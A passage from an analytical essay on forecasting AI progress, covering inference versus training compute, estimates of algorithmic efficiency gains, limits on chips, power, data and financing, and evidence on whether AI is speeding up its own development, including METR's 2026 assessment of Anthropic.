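A reasoning model can also do better by working on a problem for longer. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute. Results for o3 fitted the same pattern.

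Using more compute per answer may be better value than using more in training, but users pay for it with every answer. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than the models they were built on, but wrote out roughly 30 times as much reasoning per answer. He feared that once reinforcement learning became too expensive to expand, longer and costlier answers would be the only way left to improve results with more compute.

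Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the total cost had fallen to about a third even though each token cost more. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that costs generally fall five- to tenfold per year. At the tenfold rate, an ability that costs $50,000 per use would cost $500 after two years. However, small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks, so costs may fall more slowly in real work.

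Epoch AI also thinks that Ord's figure of 10,000 has little evidence behind it. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and better training methods can double the slope. I find Epoch AI's reply more convincing about costs than about limits. Harder tasks often need more steps, however cheap each step becomes, and extra attempts don't help with a problem the model can't solve at all. On BoxNet, the original model failed at two-thirds of the problems after 1,024 attempts at each. Where many attempts help, someone needs a way to recognise the right answer.

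### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers inside a company can measure it by experiment. Microsoft AI trains a series of models of increasing size with its existing method and fits a curve of loss against compute. It then trains a model with the new method and uses the curve to work out how much compute the existing method would have needed to reach the same loss. Dividing that amount by the compute the new method used gives the efficiency gain. A gain of 1.3 means the existing method would have needed 30% more compute.

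A design's measured efficiency gain depends on whether one counts arithmetic operations or training time. For one alternative design, Microsoft AI measured a gain of 1.03 in arithmetic operations but 0.82 in training time on its own machines, meaning that the design needed slightly less calculation but took much longer to train.

Outsiders can't run such experiments on the leading models, so they infer progress from published results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It adapted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to estimate a constant yearly percentage by which each parameter and each token became more effective. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). This equals an improvement of about 2.8 times a year (range 1.8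 to 5.3), which is the source of the common figure of three times.

Another method is to pick a benchmark score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through those models. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the median estimate across different scores is that the compute needed fell about 16-fold a year, while the weighted average is almost 60-fold.

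The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining and at how well models predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training. Epoch AI describes the step from GPT-4o to o1 as a major algorithmic innovation that took little extra training compute. Scores can also rise because developers train for the tests.

The benchmark method also measures how fast others catch up with the frontier, which is easier than advancing it. A follower can use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. A company that starts from an inefficient model also has more room to improve. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that it matched its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of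 the compute. A government needs the rate of catching up to estimate how soon a dangerous ability will spread, but it is the wrong rate for forecasting the best models.

Both methods are also fragile. With only a few models on each line, the benchmark method occasionally produces absurd results, such as growth of 30,000 times a year. The method of Ho and colleagues assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given time. According to Epoch AI, dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Epoch's own best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, a range too wide for a forecast to rely on a single figure.

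### Better data, and methods that need scale

Ho and colleagues' results imply that algorithmic progress improved efficiency about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind this gain by removing important ones from small models and measuring how much worse the models became. All the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain at that scale, and they estimate that those they didn't test add less than another tenfold.

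They found most of the missing gain in two changes whose value grows with compute. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In their experiments the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. The other was correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice about model size and data. When they extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, these two changes accounted for 88% of the explained gain on a logarithmic scale.

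*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, describes a hypothetical in which developers adopt the Transformer in 2018, then invent nothing for seven years but keep adding compute. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale, the usual method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms had not changed. In that case, if compute stopped growing, much of the apparent algorithmic progress would stop too.

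But the evidence for this account has a large gap, because Gundlach and colleagues' biggest models had under 30 million parameters, and they extrapolated from about 10¹⁸ operations or fewer to 10²³. Microsoft AI finds that the benefits of new methods and datasets often shrink as the compute budget grows, so it tests them at several sizes.

Better data probably explains much of the rest. Developers now filter web pages heavily, remove duplicates, pay experts to write examples and use strong models to produce training material for weaker ones. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. A program called nanochat can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The sceptical essay roughly estimates that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the chips for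 2.5 and better data for 8.

Excluding hardware, that leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or 1.9 times a year. The split is a guess by someone with no experience of training language models, but its parts do account for the total, and data is the largest of them. If the split is right, continued progress depends partly on finding or making more good data, as well as on new ideas.

### Effective compute

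Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, slightly faster than the 4.1-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, and algorithms improve threefold a year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, doubling about every three months and reaching 225 times its starting level after two years. Under the 2022 scaling law, this growth would cut the reducible loss by about 34% a year, compared with about 22% from the growth in physical compute alone.

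The result is only as accurate as the two estimates used to calculate it. Epoch AI's estimate for software ranges from 2 to 50 times a year, so with the same growth in compute, the result ranges from 10 to 250 times a year.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that they are independent. If some methods help only at large scale, part of the factor of 3 comes from the growth in compute, so the factor would fall if compute stopped growing. The sceptical essay puts improvements in core learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the correction to model size, at only about 30% a year, but AI systems that do algorithmic research might raise the rate.

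It is also easy to count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, finds that they spend more time waiting for one another, and writes better software to restore the original efficiency. The essay warns that someone inside the company might call this a gain in algorithms, although the compute figures already include the full benefit of the new chips.

### Does lower loss mean greater ability?

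Critics of this approach correctly object that loss falls slowly and is not the same as ability. In the Chinchilla example, ten times the compute lowered the total loss by less than 4%. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct next token rose only from 14.4% to 15.5%. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but very different abilities.

One explanation is that a model's average loss can barely change even when the model improves greatly on the few tokens that matter most. Suppose that one token in fifty decides whether a proof works, and that the model's probability of choosing it correctly rises from 10% to 50%. The model is now much better at proofs, and its loss on that token falls by 1.61, but its average loss over all fifty tokens falls by only 0.03.

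A second answer concerns long tasks in which a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ, so the longest task it can finish half the time has ln 0.5/ln *p* steps.

| Success rate per step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. The length of tasks a model can complete can therefore grow quickly even when its accuracy per step improves slowly.

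But this calculation doesn't fully explain the trend. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step means eliminating nine mistakes in ten. If mistakes fell in proportion to the reducible loss, that would take about 3 million times the effective compute with the 2022 constants, or about 400,000 times with the 2024 ones. Even if effective compute grew 15-fold a year, the length of task would double only every 17 to 20 months, whereas METR's time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023. Either mistakes per step must have fallen much faster than pretraining loss, or something else must have lengthened the tasks.

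Error correction and reinforcement learning are good candidates for that something else. Real agents can run tests, notice a mistake and fix it, so one error need not make the whole task fail, and reinforcement learning can teach them to do this. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this skill. Microsoft AI explains that a test of loss gives the model the correct preceding text at every step, so it never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

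The assumption that mistakes occur at random is also doubtful. If they occurred with the same probability at every step, the 50% time horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For GPT-5 it was about 5.5 times, and on most tasks of similar length the model either always succeeded or always failed. This suggests that the model can do some kinds of work and not others, in which case making each step more reliable won't give it the abilities it lacks.

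The scaling laws therefore give good reason to expect that more effective compute will keep lowering the loss, but they don't predict the length of tasks that models will be able to finish. To predict that, forecasters still have to rely on the measured trend in time horizons and assume that developers will keep improving post-training at the recent rate.

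## Checking whether the inputs can keep growing

Steady progress requires developers to keep multiplying their compute every year, which they can do only if chips, electricity, data centres, training data and money grow fast enough. They need all of these at once, so a shortage of any one can hold back the rest.

For *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, Epoch AI measured how fast each input had been growing, looked for the causes, and assumed that growth would continue unless it found a clear reason to expect otherwise. It found no such reason before 2030, when the largest training run would use about 10²⁹ operations. It thought the most likely causes of a slowdown were a loss of confidence among investors, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or power. In 2024, Epoch AI had reached a similar figure, 2 × 10²⁹, by starting from suppliers' expansion plans instead.

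The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of figures updated in November 2026. The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Fivefold annual growth from there would reach 10²⁹ in late 2028, more than a year early. But Grok 4 was still the largest known run a year later, when the trend implied one five times as big. Outsiders can't tell whether companies have kept larger runs secret or growth has slowed.

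The table shows how fast each input is growing and what could stop it. Most of the dates are rough extrapolations.

| Input | Growth per year | Nearest limit | When it could bind | Sign that it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.5 times (computing power sold) | Memory and packaging | Now for customers, 2028–2030 for the largest runs | Rising rental prices |
| Electricity | 2.1 times (largest runs) | A few gigawatts for one run | About 2028 | Finished buildings waiting for power |
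| Data centres | 3.3 times (largest site) | Two years to build | By 2028 | Late openings, renting from rivals |
| Training data | 2.7 times | Stock of public text | 2027–2030 | Gains only where answers are checkable |
| Length of a run | 1.4 times | About nine months | About 2027 | Runs stop getting longer |
| Money | 3.5 times (cost of a run) | Lenders' trust in future revenue | No reliable date | Dearer debt, cancelled leases |

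### Chips, power and buildings

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, as bottlenecks for 2025. The processors themselves have not been the main obstacle. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

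Chips are already scarce. The price of renting one for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Better chips normally make older ones cheaper to rent, so a rise is a strong sign of shortage. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) also found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Developers can prioritize training over serving customers, so the shortage has not necessarily slowed the largest training runs.

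Electricity use grows more slowly than compute because chips become more efficient. Even so, *AI in 2030* projects that the largest training run will need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than almost any power plant produces. If power demand grows 2.1 times a year until then, the largest run would need about 1 gigawatt in 2027 and 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. Epoch AI concedes that runs beyond the low gigawatts may be unmanageable by 2030, in which case power would start to limit growth around 2028.

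Developers can get around this by generating their own power, with gas turbines or with solar panels and batteries, or by splitting a training run across several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google and OpenAI had already used multiple clusters for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. Total supply is less of a problem than getting several gigawatts to the right places on time, since Epoch AI expects AI to use only 1.2% to 2.4% of the world's electricity by 2030.

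A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that will open in 2028 are already under construction or about to be. The largest data centre today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would reach the equivalent of 6 million H100s by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to be more than twice the size of Colossus 2, should have only 3.7 million by then. Unless a bigger site opens first, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months. Developers could make up the shortfall by linking sites.

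Some companies can't wait two years. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

### Training data

*AI in 2030* estimates that people have written between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text. It projects that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030, especially if developers keep training small models on unusually large amounts of text.

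Microsoft AI's 2026 model was trained on 30 trillion tokens. If datasets keep growing 2.7-fold a year from there, a training run will need 100 trillion tokens after 1.2 years and 1,000 trillion after 3.5 years. By this rough estimate, the stock of text would run out between about 2027 and 2030. Images, video and audio might increase the stock tenfold, which would add another 2.3 years, but only if a model learns as much from them as from text, and Epoch AI is unsure that it would.

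The supply of synthetic data, which is training material written by models, is not fixed in this way. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Most of that text would teach a model little, since a model can only write what it has already learned to write. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because the checker's scores add information that the model did not have. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning training generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions.

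With these methods, developers need less new text but more compute and more hard problems whose answers a computer can check. Such problems are much scarcer in management or history than in programming, so a data shortage is more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it.

### How long a run can last

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs. This can't go on for long, because a run largely commits the developer to the chips and methods available when it starts. A rival that starts later with better ones can finish first.

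Suppose a developer needs a model by a certain date, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year. A training run of *d* years must start *d* years before that date, using the chips and methods available then. Its effective compute is therefore proportional to *d* · e^(−*gd*), which is greatest when *d* = 1/*g*. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, then *g* = ln(3 × 1.49) ≈ 1.5, and the best length is about 0.67 years, or eight months.

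That is close to nine months, the longest run Epoch AI considers economic. It expects the largest runs to reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would fall to about 2.9-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

### A consistency check

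Each of these trends could plausibly continue for a few more years, but they can't all continue together. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's AI compute doubles every year. *AI in 2030* put that share at about 2.5% in 2025. The table starts from 2%, holds the length of runs constant, and also includes two milder assumptions.

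| Years from now | Training 5×, chips 2.5× | Training 4×, chips 2.5× | Training 5×, chips 3.3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% | 7% |
| 4 | 32% | 13% | 11% |
| 5 | 64% | 21% | 16% |
| 6 | 128% | 34% | 24% |

The last column uses the growth of all installed chips since 2022, which Emberson put at 3.3-fold a year in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That average includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the installed stock will gradually slow to the same rate, so the first column is the better guide to the long run.

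A share of 128% is impossible, and the trend would have to end well before that. The company doing the training also needs compute to serve its customers and run experiments, and its rivals hold some of the world's chips. A company that controlled 40% of the world's AI compute and devoted half of it to a single run would reach a share of 20%. The share in the first column reaches that level in a little over three years.

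Training compute would then have to slow to the growth rate of chip supply, unless chip production sped up or the company took chips away from its customers, which would cut the revenue that pays for the chips. Performance per dollar is currently growing 1.49 times a year, so for computing power to grow fivefold a year, spending on chips must grow by a factor of 5/1.49, or about 3.4. Epoch AI suggests AI investment of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. Growing 3.4 times a year for three years would bring it to $39 trillion, more than a third of current world output.

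Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for whole companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. Epoch AI concludes that the growth in compute behind recent progress can't last unless AI first transforms the economy.

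Progress wouldn't necessarily stop if spending on chips levelled off. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up 60% of the installed stock. If spending then stayed flat and chips kept improving 1.49-fold a year, the stock would still grow by 89% in the first year, 70% in the second and 62% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. That is much slower than compute grows now, but still fast by the standards of most industries.

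### Whether revenue can pay for it

The cost of training a frontier model has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2, which matches the growth in training compute. Most of that growth has therefore come from higher spending rather than better performance per dollar.

Anthropic's accounts show the scale. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company blamed mainly the high price of compute on short-term contracts, along with $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. (A much larger net loss, $23.3 billion, came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible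 notes.)

Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Only $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and Anthropic can cover that with its $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But even if it spread the remaining $825 billion over ten years, it would owe more each year than it now takes in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments.

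Optimists can point out that revenue has grown faster than they predicted. *AI in 2030* assumed that AI companies' revenue would triple each year, enough to reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, and Anthropic's grew twelvefold in the year to September. Lenders have also paid for construction in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors lent $34.5 billion for chips alone. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. The other $4.5 billion had no such protection and carried 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest protected part. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit developers reach.

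The same deals worry people who see a bubble, in which companies borrow and build for customers who never arrive. Broadcom's guarantee moves much of the risk of default to a supplier whose own sales would collapse at the same moment. The largest technology companies also have less room to absorb losses. Epoch AI expected their capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue rose by $1 billion in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew by $3 billion, to $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Nvidia and Oracle depend on OpenAI honouring its contracts. Customers may also resist the cost, as Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue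 by about $600 million.

A useful test is whether a company's revenue grows faster than its spending on compute. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Four quarters of 47% growth would multiply its revenue by about 4.6, slightly more than its compute spending, which grows fourfold each year. Anthropic would fail the test if its quarterly revenue growth fell below 41%. OpenAI already fails, because its compute spending triples each year while its revenue, at the second-quarter rate, would grow only 1.9-fold.

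One of the two leading companies can therefore pay for its growth from revenue, by a narrow margin, and the other can't yet. This makes a sharp cut in spending a real possibility within a few years, even if the technology keeps improving. Such a cut would delay the next, larger data centres, though the chips already installed would remain.

### What a compute slowdown would do to capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to estimate the effect on METR's time horizon. It has two equations:

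*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

The first makes the time horizon *Y* depend on effective compute, the product of algorithmic quality *A* and training compute *C*. The second makes algorithmic progress depend on the compute available for experiments, *E*. The constant λ measures how much extra experiments help, and a higher β means new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Slower growth in compute therefore slows both training and the search for better algorithms.

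Since the time horizon and compute had both grown at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues inferred that their growth rates are proportional. If the growth rate of compute halved, the growth rate of the time horizon would eventually halve too. As a check, they compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since the algorithms are the same within each family. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models.

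They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI model would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

Those dates are already outdated because they assume the old seven-month doubling time. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, its logarithmic growth rate would fall by 43%. By the same rule, the newer doubling time of 131 days would rise to 230, and going from a 12-hour horizon to a month-long one would take 29 months instead of 16.

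The time horizon began growing faster in 2024 with no known matching jump in the growth of total research compute, which casts some doubt on strict proportionality. Reasoning models were the more likely cause of the speedup, and another discovery of that kind could offset slower growth in compute. The model also leaves out research labour, human or artificial, as a limit on progress.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a model that includes AI's contribution to research. In the model, the pace of progress equals research productivity, which rises with AI capability, times the square root of research compute. Quadrupling compute therefore doubles the pace, and losing three-quarters of it halves the pace. Research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute between when AI first automates coding and when it surpasses top human experts in every field. In the main scenario, the first half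 of the progress between those two stages takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

The two models differ most on what would happen if compute stopped growing. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, growth in the time horizon would eventually fall to zero. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, progress would continue and even speed up, because each improvement in AI would make the existing chips more productive for research. But the tenfold gain in research speed is an assumption, and a forecast that relies on it needs evidence that AI is already making its developers' research much faster.

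## Testing whether AI speeds up its own development

A better machine does better research, but the remaining research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Progress speeds up only if the improvement in research outweighs the added difficulty. An intelligence explosion is therefore less certain than the British mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965. He argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design machines cleverer than itself, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

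Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this comparison into a test of whether AI shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They mostly avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people apply it to any technology that helps to improve itself and others only to fully automated research.

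### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The test uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. In the table, algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments.

| Elasticity | Input that rises by 1% | Output that responds |
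|---|---|---|
| *s* | Algorithmic efficiency | Speed of further improvement, for the same research effort |
| *r* | Research effort | Speed of further improvement |
| *u* | AI capability | Research effort |
| *k* | Algorithmic efficiency | AI capability |

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% while the number of people and chips stays fixed. Capability rises by *k*%, which raises research effort by *u* × *k*% and the speed of improvement by *r* × *u* × *k*%. The efficiency gain also changes that speed directly by *s*%, since past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder. But efficiency is now 1% higher, so improvements must come more than 1% faster for its percentage growth rate to rise. The condition is therefore

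*s* + *r* × *u* × *k* > 1

If *s* is below 1, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − *s* gives

*r*/(1 − *s*) × *u* × *k* > 1

The first factor is the return to research, *s*, which measures how much progress a given increase in effort produces as ideas become harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *s* is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

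### Why full automation is not enough

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it, so that *u* × *k* = 1. If *s* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.35, the return to research is 0.7 and the condition fails. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 11% longer than the one before. If *r* is 0.65 instead, the return is 1.3 and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Both cases assume full automation, so automation alone doesn't determine whether the doublings get faster.

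Even when the condition holds, it may not hold for long. Suppose two processes each use half of a training run's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute use to zero would double overall efficiency, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at optimising algorithms but not at most of the work people pay for.

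But the condition can hold before AI automates everything. Revenue from better models also buys more chips and data, which can produce acceleration even when the research loop alone is too weak. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to work more slowly.

They then put rough numbers into the condition. Algorithmic improvement and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so they set the return to research at ln 3/ln 3 = 1. With that return, the next tenfold gain in efficiency comes as quickly as the last only if research effort has also risen tenfold. A tenfold gain adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which they use to measure capability, so research effort must grow at a continuous rate of about 15% per point.

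The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Even if that report is accurate, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, which makes the left side of the condition about 0.56, well short of 1.

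Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. If software progress is tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the return to research would be 2.1 and the left side about 1.2. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and that the gain per point is rising.

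### Counts of code, surveys and a trial

The hardest elasticity to measure is *u*, the response of research effort to better AI. Companies mostly publish counts of code instead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. At that time, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its software, according to Tom's Hardware. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude's share was over 90% in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

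If these counts are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, but nothing else suggests that research output rose as much. When code becomes easier to produce, people write more of it for each result, and they write programs that would not have been worth the time before. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

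Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Suppose researchers once spent half their time coding, and every project needs the same amount of code and other work. Even if coding became instant, they could finish at most twice as many projects and write at most twice as much code. If they write eight times as much, they must have changed the kind of work they do or be using more code per project. A reader of Kwa's post suggested that teams now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

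Anthropic has also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This measure is more relevant, but Claude models supplied the ratings behind it, and models could lead a quarter of the work while contributing few of the important discoveries.

Surveys of staff have their own problems. Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview, and four thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the surrounding software, according to METR's (2026) study of optimisation ability. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a similar survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees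 4x more productive*, Redwood Research explains that for a fourfold speed-up, AI would have to be as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in one, including meetings and thinking, which it considers very unlikely.

A controlled trial avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models came out about four months apart, or roughly five ECI points at the recent pace of 15 points a year. The speed-up is therefore about 12% per point, not far below the 15% threshold. But the trial was a pilot, and the gain across all research is probably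 smaller because well-defined tasks like this one suit AI best.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve rather than measure the inputs. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

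METR's main finding is that progress on well-specified tasks is now about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The public evidence for this comes mostly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty varies, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

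The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later speedup look larger. The unreleased models, however, strengthen the case for a lasting change, because, as Mowshowitz points out, the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old pace.

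METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. METR guesses that by October 2026, AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure.

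Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed evidence that included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't see its reasons. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. He may well be right, but the 80% is still the judgement of a small team that was not unanimous about the main finding.

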